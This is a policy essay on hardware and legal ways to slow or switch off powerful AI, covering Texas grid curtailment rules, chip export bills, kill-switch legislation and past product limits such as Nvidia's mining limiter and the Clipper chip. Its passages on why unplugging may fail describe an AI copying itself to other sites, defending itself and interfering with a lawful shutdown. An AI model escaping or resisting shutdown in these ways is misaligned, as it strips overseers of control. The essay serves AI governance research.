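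Texas has gone furthest in regulating very large loads. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, set connection rules for customers who request more than 75 megawatts at one site, enough for about 7,200 copies on ordinary chips or 720 on handicapped ones. According to the Legislature's official analysis, large customers on the high-voltage network must install equipment that allows their power to be curtailed when the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a collapse. The law firm Butler Snow writes in *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* that the duty to accept such cuts covers non-critical loads that connect after 31 December 2025. Utility Dive describes a separate voluntary scheme, and neither it nor the mandatory one depends on what the computers are doing.

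The law is meant to share costs fairly and keep the grid reliable, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Before the final stage of an emergency, the grid operator can tell a data centre with backup generators either to reduce its load or to run on the generators. Both options relieve the grid equally well, but the AI keeps running if the data centre switches to its generators.

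Other recent Texas rules have the same purpose. In July 2026 regulators approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, 2026). That month they also approved "ride-through" rules (DiGangi, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*, 2026). Such rules make large computing loads stay connected through brief disturbances, because the sudden loss of a big customer can unbalance the grid. Anyone switching off a gigawatt site in an emergency would need to allow for that risk too.

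In August the governor went further and halted new data centre connections until the state had audited every project waiting for one (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists the required disclosures, which cover ownership, power use, on-site generation, subsidies, water and effects on the community. These are close to what a safety authority would want to know, except that nobody has to say what AI the site will run. The grid operator hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

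Regulators can weaken conditions of this kind before they take effect. When the Texas regulator adopted its new connection standards in September, it dropped the non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and extended the deadlines, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

### Why unplugging may not work

A grid operator cannot switch off a data centre that has its own power station. Sites that depend on the grid usually have batteries and diesel generators to keep the computers running during a power cut, so someone would also have to enter the site and disconnect those.

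A handicap does help here. A battery holding one megawatt-hour, about as much as the batteries of fifteen electric cars combined, could run one copy for four days on ordinary chips but for less than ten hours on handicapped ones. The copy could make the battery last longer by running more slowly, but handicapped chips would still do only a tenth as much work as ordinary ones on the same charge, or on the same tank of diesel.

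An operator can also spread the work over many sites. A 10-megawatt cluster can be split into a hundred loads of 100 kilowatts, each of which looks like the load of an ordinary business. Running the same work on handicapped chips would take a thousand such sites, which means more leases, more staff and more chances for someone to talk. Splitting the work slows training, because the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate. Cutting power to one site achieves little if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

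Many data centres run other services in the same building, so a switch that cuts all the power might also shut down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Operators could reduce this problem by putting AI on separate circuits and testing them in advance. Otherwise, officials would hesitate to use the switch until they had clear evidence, which may come late.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, deals with this reluctance. It grew out of a meeting at Britain's foreign ministry where officials asked that question. The essay lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down: it gains power quickly, people don't notice the danger, it has no single point of failure, people depend on it, it can defend itself, and it spreads.

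Hardware that draws more power helps with some of these, because it slows an AI's spread and gives people longer to react. If a gigawatt site got two hours' notice, as in Québec, its 96,000 copies could do about 90 years of full-time human work before the power went off. Handicapped copies could do about nine years' worth. But people can't tell what an AI intends from how much power it uses, so they could watch a site grow for years without seeing any reason to close it.

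Dependence may be the hardest of the six to overcome. At the rental price given earlier, shutting down a gigawatt site costs about $33 million a day, and the people who would bear that cost often have access to the switch. Customers who rely on the AI for their work would also object. According to the essay, people who are emotionally attached to an AI or worry about its welfare are likely to resist too, and this kind of pressure may arrive before any AI tries to protect itself.

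It is also unclear who would switch the AI off. A utility needs a legal order to cut off a paying customer, and the Texas rules provide for one only when the grid is in trouble. A government could write a broader law, but it may not want to if it uses the same AI in its own offices or armed forces. If the site is in another country, that country's government has to agree that the danger is real.

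## Could governments require chip makers to build in a limit?

A government that can't switch off a site in another country might still control the chips before they get there. Very few companies can make an advanced accelerator, and most of them depend on technology from the United States or its allies. But no government appears to require accelerators to waste energy or cap their own power. The two American bills closest to the idea would not change how chips perform.

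### Who would have to comply

Designers have the most control over a chip's energy use, because they lay out its circuits, write its firmware and choose its power settings. Nvidia is the largest designer. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's supplying much of the rest. An order to Nvidia alone could therefore miss more than a third of the total. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators for their own data centres, and a law on chip sales might not cover chips that the designer never sells. EU product law also covers equipment that a company puts into service itself.

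Most chip designers own no factories and send their layouts to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It could refuse any design without a government certificate, but it would struggle to judge a chip's efficiency itself, because the layout contains tens of billions of transistors and none of the firmware. TSMC can also be misled about who its customers are. CSIS reports an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

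TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. These machines print whatever pattern the factory loads, so ASML can't use them to handicap a chip. It can only withhold machines and repairs from factories that break the rules. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict China's access to equipment and servicing from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls, and that negotiators had already softened the rules on servicing. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

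Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put SK Hynix at 62 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21 and Samsung at 17. Slower memory would slow text generation however the processor was designed. South Korea and the United States, where the three companies are based, could together require them to limit the memory's speed.

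China is building its own chip supply chain. Huawei and several smaller companies design accelerators, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces them without ASML's most advanced machines. China can't yet make enough of these chips to replace Nvidia's, but American and Dutch officials have little control over those it makes. If other countries' chips had a built-in limit, buyers everywhere would have a reason to consider Huawei's.

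### Four legal instruments

| Instrument | Who could impose it | Which chips it would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product standard | Any national government or the EU | Chips sold or installed in its territory, wherever they come from |
| Export licence | Mainly the United States | Chips that cross a border, including foreign-made ones that rely on American technology |
| Purchasing condition | Any large buyer | Chips that the buyer pays for or rents |
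| International agreement | The countries that sign it | Chips made or used in those countries |

A product standard could easily contain a power ceiling. The EU limited vacuum cleaners to 1,600 watts in 2014 and to 900 watts in 2017, and a similar rule could limit an accelerator's power. A handicap on efficiency would need new legislation, because existing laws on energy standards aim to improve efficiency. In the United States, for instance, the Department of Energy has to choose the standard that improves efficiency as much as is technologically feasible and economically justified.

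Export licensing gives the government better legal tools. The US Commerce Department already decides which accelerators may leave the country, and it can attach conditions to a licence. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American tools or software, including much of TSMC's output. The rules introduced in 2023 use a score to determine which chips need a licence. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The invented chip, which performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 16,000, and the main threshold is 4,800. (A further test uses speed relative to the chip's area.) Throttling the chip to a tenth of its speed would reduce the score to 1,600. An efficiency handicap would leave it at 16,000, because the formula doesn't include energy use.

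Export controls have a large gap because they don't apply to chips used domestically. The biggest AI sites in operation are all in the United States, so a limit on exported chips would slow everyone except the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI first.

Purchasing conditions are the quickest to introduce, because a government needs nobody's permission to decide what it buys. But AI companies buy far more accelerators than governments do, and a supplier could sell a limited model to governments and the ordinary one to everyone else. Government orders might be most useful for funding a first design. Many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and they could make the exemption depend on the type of chip.

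An international agreement could cover the whole supply chain. Even without China, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together limit most of the advanced chips made today. But if China stayed out, only its companies would be free to improve their chips. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement built around both the United States and China for a similar reason.

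### Measuring energy per operation

To test a chip, an inspector needs a task with a known number of operations. One such task is multiplying two square tables of numbers, which is the arithmetic AI models do most. If each table has *n* rows and *n* columns, the task takes about 2*n*³ operations, or 8.8 × 10^12 when *n* is 16,384. The invented chip finishes a task of that size in 8.8 milliseconds and uses 8.8 joules.

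The inspector would repeat the multiplication for several minutes until the chip's temperature settled, record the energy with a meter on the chip's power supply, and divide it by the number of operations. Under a law requiring a tenfold handicap, a chip would have to use at least 88 joules for each multiplication.

Regulators run comparable tests on refrigerators and servers, whose makers want them to do well. Under a handicap law, the maker would want the chip to waste energy during the test and run efficiently afterwards. One efficient result would prove that the chip was illegal, but wasteful results could never prove that it was legal, because they would cover only the tasks and settings tested, and the inspector might have missed a more efficient combination of number format, voltage and software.

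A maker could exploit this in several ways. The firmware could detect the standard multiplication and waste energy only then, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. If the law specified 16-bit numbers, the maker could make those circuits inefficient and leave the 4-bit ones efficient, which would suit most companies running finished models. The maker could also waste the energy in a separate part on the circuit board, such as a poor voltage converter, which the owner could replace after delivery.

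Inspectors could respond by buying chips anonymously, measuring power at the chip itself and changing the task from one test to the next. A test that runs a real language model and measures joules per token would be harder to cheat on than one that uses a single multiplication. The authority might also pay engineers to find settings that get around the limit, although a chip's owner who found one would gain more by keeping it secret. Makers could also challenge the test in court. In 2018 an EU court struck down the energy label for vacuum cleaners after Dyson complained that the official test used empty dust containers.

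Inspectors could check some limits without measuring a chip's energy use. With an electron microscope, an inspector can see whether a chip has the coarse transistors of a 28-nanometre process, and can compare its circuits with the approved design to check that nobody has added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Rules that require an old manufacturing process or ban certain circuits are therefore easier to enforce than a limit set in joules, although it is harder to predict how much they would reduce efficiency.

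### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal closest to requiring a mechanism on chips, is about their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced accelerators to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the vote as 42 to 0.

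In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version of the Act to the annual defence bill. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a reliable way to verify whether each exported accelerator had gone somewhere illegal. Regular site inspections could be enough, as could a declaration by a trusted American company that it still had every chip, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Another option is for the chip to exchange signals with a server at a known place, so that the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. The rule would cover accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or network chips.

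A power limit would fit badly into this law. Huizenga's text lists things it must not be read as ordering the department to do. These include requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch", demanding location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, placing duties on manufacturers that don't design the chips they make, and applying the rules to chips inside the United States. A mandatory power limit in every accelerator would conflict with most of that list.

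Supporters of the Act have slightly overstated the point. In *The Chip Security Act*, a guide written to answer critics, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's wording only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require them, and it preserves the department's other powers under export law. Those powers might still let a future administration allow exports only of deliberately limited chips.

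The chip industry opposed even location checks. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing into them could damage trust in American chips. A joint letter from CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have technical experts in industry and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate such mechanisms before requiring them. *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, raises the objection that a mechanism added to protect a chip might give attackers a new way in.

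Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips and who cosponsored the Act, recalled, however, that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. The account rests on Foster's word, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for confirmation.

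Nvidia's later conduct makes his account easier to believe. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country, which is all the Act requires. But location tracking reveals little about whether Nvidia could build a handicap that its customers can't remove.

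Foster has wanted to go further from the start. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described his plan for a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. This would resemble the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Foster's stated purpose is still to stop smuggling, but once every chip had to check a licence, a government could add a speed limit to the licence without requiring new hardware.

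By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Faisal reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the full text, with new requirements for businesses to track their chips, though negotiators may have changed Huizenga's wording. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House might vote that week.

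### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other bill does concern slowing and stopping AI, but it regulates the companies that run the models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

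The bill's text is weaker on throttling than that description. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring throttling, which is in a separate list of gradual measures. These include reducing the speed of inference or the computing allotted to a model, and a developer could do both in software.

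The bill would apply to companies that offer a powerful model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million to rent. At the rental price given earlier for a gigawatt site, $100 million buys about 29 million hours on one current chip. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 10^26 operations, the size of a recent frontier training run. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more of it, so the threshold in operations will rise unless the Secretary lowers the dollar figure when updating the definitions, as the bill requires every year.

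The Secretary could order the company to act after a serious incident, such as an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey during the appeal or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Renting out a gigawatt site brings in about $33 million a day, so a large company might prefer to pay the fine for a while. The government could also take the company to court.

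A switch in the developer's software, unlike a limit in the chips, can't stop a stolen copy from running on someone else's machines. The bill also applies only to models offered to others, so it wouldn't cover a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

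### Laws that demand efficiency

A law requiring chips to waste energy would conflict directly with fewer existing rules than one might expect, given that governments have spent decades telling manufacturers to make electrical goods use less energy. This is mostly because efficiency laws for data centres rarely cover the chips.

The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a maximum of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026, and a Chinese government plan of 2024 aimed for 1.25 at new large sites. A site that uses 100 megawatts for computing and 20 for cooling and other overheads has a ratio of 1.2. If its owner installs chips that need ten times as much power for the same work, and the overheads grow in proportion, the site uses 1,000 megawatts for computing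 and 200 for overheads, and the ratio is still 1.2.

The EU's 2019 regulation for servers applies to the equipment itself. It limits the power servers draw when idle and sets a minimum efficiency when they are working, but exempts high-performance computing servers and those with integrated accelerators from both rules. California limits the power desktop computers draw while idle or asleep, and other states have similar rules. Because of these rules, Dell stopped shipping some gaming computers to six states in 2021. A handicap that wasted energy only during calculations would comply with an idle limit.

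European data centres above 500 kilowatts also have to report their energy use, and a tenfold handicap would push many small sites over that threshold. The bigger conflict is political, because a minister who had promised to cut electricity use would have to defend a law that raised it.

The one known case of efficiency rules threatening sales of AI chips is in China. In March 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the country's planning agency was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new and expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20, then its main AI chip for China, did not meet them. The agency had discouraged some large companies from buying the H20 but had not enforced the requirements strictly, and the chip continued to sell well. Any later effect of the requirements is impossible to isolate, because the US government began requiring a licence for H20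 exports in April and Chinese officials later raised security objections to the chip. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Later that year the same newspaper reported that Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. The subsidy suggests that a government will accept inefficient chips if they serve a goal it cares about enough, which for China was independence from Nvidia.

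A moderate power ceiling avoids most of this trouble because it makes chips more efficient, so it could satisfy both an efficiency regulator and a safety regulator. The two would conflict only over a limit that made chips less efficient.

### Old chips, slow design and other countries

A law requiring a limit in new chips would not affect the roughly 20 million leading AI chips that companies already own. Owners normally replace their chips after several years because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. If the newer chips had a built-in limit, owners would keep the old ones until they broke.

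Suppose the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise triple every year, and that from today a law cuts the computing each new chip does per unit of electricity to a tenth, while new chips still receive as much electricity as planned. Without the law, capacity would grow from 1 unit to 9 in two years. With it, the 8 new units would shrink to 0.8, for a total of 1.8. The law would cut total capacity by 80 per cent, but the old chips would still supply more than half of what remained. They would become extremely valuable, and their owners would have a strong incentive to move them to wherever the rules were weakest.

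That calculation assumes that makers could comply at once, but a new accelerator usually takes two to four years to go from planning to mass production. If unrestricted chips stayed on sale for two years after the law passed, capacity would be nine times as large by the time the first restricted chip arrived, and larger still if buyers stockpiled. Makers could add a limit in firmware much sooner, but it would be easier to remove.

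The Chip Security Act gives an idea of how long rule-making takes even when the technology exists. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, compares two versions of the bill and finds that the deadline for basic security mechanisms slipped from 180 days to a year. Stronger ones might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, and better software would probably make up for a tenfold handicap in less time than that.

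CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of the reduced chips Nvidia made for export reached China through grey markets. Under a handicap law, smugglers would also bring unrestricted chips from countries outside the rule into countries that had banned them, where one chip would do the work of ten legal ones on the same electricity. Customs officers would need to tell legal chips from banned ones, which is another argument for making the difference visible in the silicon.

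Foreign competition would also weaken support for the law. Huizenga's text allows the Secretary of Commerce to waive the location rules if foreign chips without such mechanisms are plentiful and the rules harm American competitiveness and security. A built-in performance limit would hurt American sales far more than a location check, which barely affects what a chip can do, so pressure for a waiver would begin immediately.

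Nvidia has fought milder laws than this one. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill to restrict chip exports. Nvidia's support for location tracking is a real change, but its slogan, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is still "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

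Other users would object too, since people also use accelerators to forecast the weather, design drugs and render films. Lawmakers could reduce the opposition by exempting chips sold for gaming and other personal uses, as Huizenga does by covering only data-centre chips. But a gaming GPU can run models that were at the frontier a year or so earlier, and an owner can connect many of these GPUs. Limiting only data-centre chips would make gaming GPUs the most efficient legal hardware for AI.

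## Would manufacturers comply, and have such limits held before?

A chip maker that alone made its chips less energy-efficient would lose most of its customers, because AI companies are short of electricity and want as much computing as possible from each watt. By the earlier estimates, a one-gigawatt site earns about $12 billion a year renting out its computing and spends about $1.3 billion on power and buildings, which leaves $10.7 billion for chips, staff and profit.

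If the owner filled the same site with chips that have a tenfold handicap, it would have a tenth as much computing to rent out, worth $1.2 billion. Power and buildings would still cost $1.3 billion, so the owner would lose money even if the chips were free. With a twofold handicap, the owner would have $4.7 billion left to pay for chips, less than half as much as without the handicap.

### Two makers and a handicap

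Suppose two makers, A and B, share the market equally and each earns a profit of 50. If A alone adopts a tenfold handicap, its chips are worthless to buyers, and B takes most of A's customers. If both adopt the handicap, computing becomes scarce and its price rises, so buyers will pay for handicapped chips. In Gan's model, customers with a tenth of the computing still get 32 per cent of the value, so each maker might earn about 15.

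The last column adds a law that makes chip makers pay for harm done by AI. Its figures assume claims take 80 per cent of the profit on ordinary chips and none on handicapped ones.

| What they sell | Profit of A and B | Profit with liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both ordinary | 50 and 50 | 10 and 10 |
| A handicapped, B ordinary | 0 and 90 | 0 and 18 |
| Both handicapped | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |

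Without liability, a joint promise to adopt the handicap would not help, because both makers earn more when neither adopts it. Liability at 80 per cent creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each maker would earn 15 if both adopted the handicap and 10 if neither did, but each still does better with ordinary chips whatever the other does, so they would need an enforceable promise. If claims took more than about 83 per cent, neither maker would gain by breaking the promise, but neither would want to adopt the handicap first.

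Liability on that scale is hard to imagine. A company earning $100 billion a year would have to expect claims of $80 billion a year. At a 1 per cent annual chance of disaster, each disaster would have to produce $8 trillion in claims, and the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid them. The courts would also have to hold the chip maker liable, even though the company that trained or ran the AI is the more obvious defendant.

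Compulsory insurance would partly solve the bankruptcy problem, because the maker would pay a premium every year before anything went wrong. But an insurer would have to know how much a handicap reduces the risk, and there are no past claims to learn from. No insurer could cover trillions of dollars either. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957, partly because private insurers would not take on the whole risk.

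Purchasing rules are easier to arrange but change less. If buyers with a fifth of the market insisted on limited chips, A would probably make a special version for them and keep selling ordinary chips to everyone else.

### Agreeing to make worse products

A joint promise between rivals could also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids companies to agree on limiting what they offer, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler had revealed the arrangement and paid nothing.)

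In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, because customers would save on electricity. Chipmakers, by contrast, would be asking to make their products deliberately less efficient, and would have to show that the public gained enough in safety to make up for it. They would face less legal risk if they lobbied together for a law that bound them all.

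Burns, who wants limits on chips for environmental reasons, doubts that the established companies will adopt them on their own. They might accept a limit that helps their customers, as carmakers sometimes do. Volkswagen held the basic version of its electric ID.4 to 160 kilometres per hour to save battery range (Fortune, 2021). A moderate power ceiling similarly helps chip customers by getting more computing out of the same electricity. A limit meant to handicap the chip has no such benefit, so the most useful precedents are limits that at least some customers disliked.

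### Nvidia's limit on mining

In February 2021 Nvidia limited how fast a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then used proof-of-work, because miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. No government had asked for the limit. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explained that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. If the card drew the same power while mining at half speed, each unit of mining would take twice the energy, but Wuebbling gave no power figures.

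Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners on the same day. The cards had no display outputs and ran at a lower peak voltage and clock speed, which made them more efficient at mining. Nvidia could therefore please gamers and still sell to miners.

An Nvidia spokesman told customers that the driver, chip and firmware worked together to prevent anyone from removing the limit on Ethereum mining (TechPowerUp, 2021). AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* doubted from the start that the limit would hold, because limits in driver software tend not to last. Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* that by 19 May 2022 miners could partly or fully get around all three versions of the limiter.

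Shilov judges in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* that the limiter still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners. Ethereum stopped using proof-of-work in September 2022, and Nvidia then apparently removed the limit from its drivers, though Shilov's evidence is a Reddit user's report.

Nvidia might be willing to limit AI work on gaming cards for similar reasons. Such a limit would push AI companies towards its much more expensive data-centre chips. It would also partly close the gap left by a law that covered only those chips, but it would not restrict AI work on them.

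### Slower chips for China

The US government has had more success in getting Nvidia to sell slower accelerators, because the alternative was to sell none. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second (Lee 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. The slower links mattered most in data centres where thousands of chips work together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues 2024) lists physical limits on these links as a possible way to enforce caps on computing.

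This arrangement lasted about a year. In October 2023 the government closed what it regarded as a loophole by banning the A800 and the similar H800 (Fortune, 2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around the new line to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day", according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one of the best open models of the time on 2,048 H800s, despite their slower links.

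Nvidia redesigned its chip for China anyway. The new chip, the H20, did about 14 per cent as many operations per second as the company's high-end chip, according to an analyst's estimate in Mobile World Live. The H20 was rated at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, so the H20 used roughly four times as much energy per operation. It may be the closest anyone has come to selling an AI chip with an efficiency handicap, although the inefficiency was a by-product of limiting speed. The H20 also kept very fast memory, which made it good at generating text.

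Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. In April the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed. The analyst thought it unlikely that Nvidia could sell the leftover chips in other countries, because customers there could buy faster ones.

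The limits on these chips seem to have held, but customers had other ways to get computing power. Some smuggled in unrestricted chips, and others could rent them in foreign data centres. The US government issued a rule against such rentals in November 2026, CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

China's government also wanted its companies to depend less on American chips. After Washington agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much faster H200, Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A country limited to weaker chips for years may build its own chip industry and stop buying foreign chips, even when better ones are offered.

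### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, limited secrecy instead of speed. It encrypted telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key that police with a court order could use to listen in. The manufacturer set each chip's key permanently and protected the chip against reverse engineering.

The US government wanted the chip because AT&T was about to sell a telephone encryption device that police couldn't tap. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, the director of the FBI phoned AT&T's chief executive, who agreed to use Clipper if the scheme became a national standard. The government also promised to buy many of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the company recalled the earlier models and that no other company ever made a full product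 based on the scheme.

The Clipper chip did not become the standard AT&T wanted. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that use of the chip was voluntary even for federal agencies, and that private customers could choose other encryption. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the series, including versions without Clipper. The government was the only major customer, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

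Blaze showed in April 1994 that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption while defeating the government's access. The EFF, a digital rights group, considers the proposal dead by 1996, though officials pursued softer versions for longer. The chip probably failed more for commercial reasons than technical ones. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* and concluded that the decisive argument came from American technology companies, which said that foreigners would not buy products the US government could unlock. A former lawyer for the National Security Agency told them that "nobody looked too closely" at that claim. Another former agency official thought that court rulings mattered more.

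The same industry was much more cooperative when it could gain new customers. In October 1996 the government offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys, which are 65,536 times harder to guess than the 40-bit keys allowed before. In return, the companies had to commit to building products that allowed keys to be recovered. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop such products, and it grew to more than fifty members. Governments could offer chip makers a similar bargain by letting them export limited accelerators to countries that can't buy the ordinary ones.

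Nvidia now cites the Clipper chip as a reason to reject built-in controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls a hard-wired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and warns that hackers could exploit it. This is a serious objection to a throttle that obeys remote commands, but it applies much less to a fixed handicap, which doesn't accept commands. Nvidia has also sold chips with limits that customers couldn't switch off.

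### The 250-kilometre-per-hour agreement

German car makers kept to a voluntary limit for far longer. When BMW launched a twelve-cylinder 7 Series in 1987, it capped the top speed at 250 kilometres per hour, which helped defuse a push for a general speed limit on the autobahn. Mercedes, Audi and others followed, according to Just Auto, but Porsche did not. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* traces the agreement to a Green Party campaign in the 1970s, which can't be quite right because the party was founded in 1980.

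Each maker enforced the limit in its cars' electronics, and nobody punished a maker that left it out. The agreement held for about 18 years before makers began to exceed the limit. Around 2005 Audi quietly sold a few cars limited to 280 km/h, and Mercedes offered its fastest models at 280 or 300 km/h to customers who asked. One executive complained that unlimited six-cylinder cars were overtaking expensive limited ones. A Porsche Boxster, for example, could reach 256 km/h. An industry analyst said that the limit had existed only on paper for years, because many owners had it removed.

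Germany never passed the general speed limit that the makers feared. DW's *Germany's Autobahn* reports that several attempts to introduce one have failed and that only about 30 per cent of the motorways have a speed limit. As the threat of a law faded, the makers had less to gain from restraint. Daimler, then the owner of Mercedes-Benz, told Fortune (2020) that it was a good idea "not to restrict customers".

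### What made a limit last

| | Mining limiter | Chips for China | Clipper chip | Car speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did buyers want it? | Gamers did, miners did not | No | Very few did | Few did, but few needed more speed |
| Where was it? | Mainly driver and firmware | Set at manufacture | Fixed in the chip | Changeable electronics |
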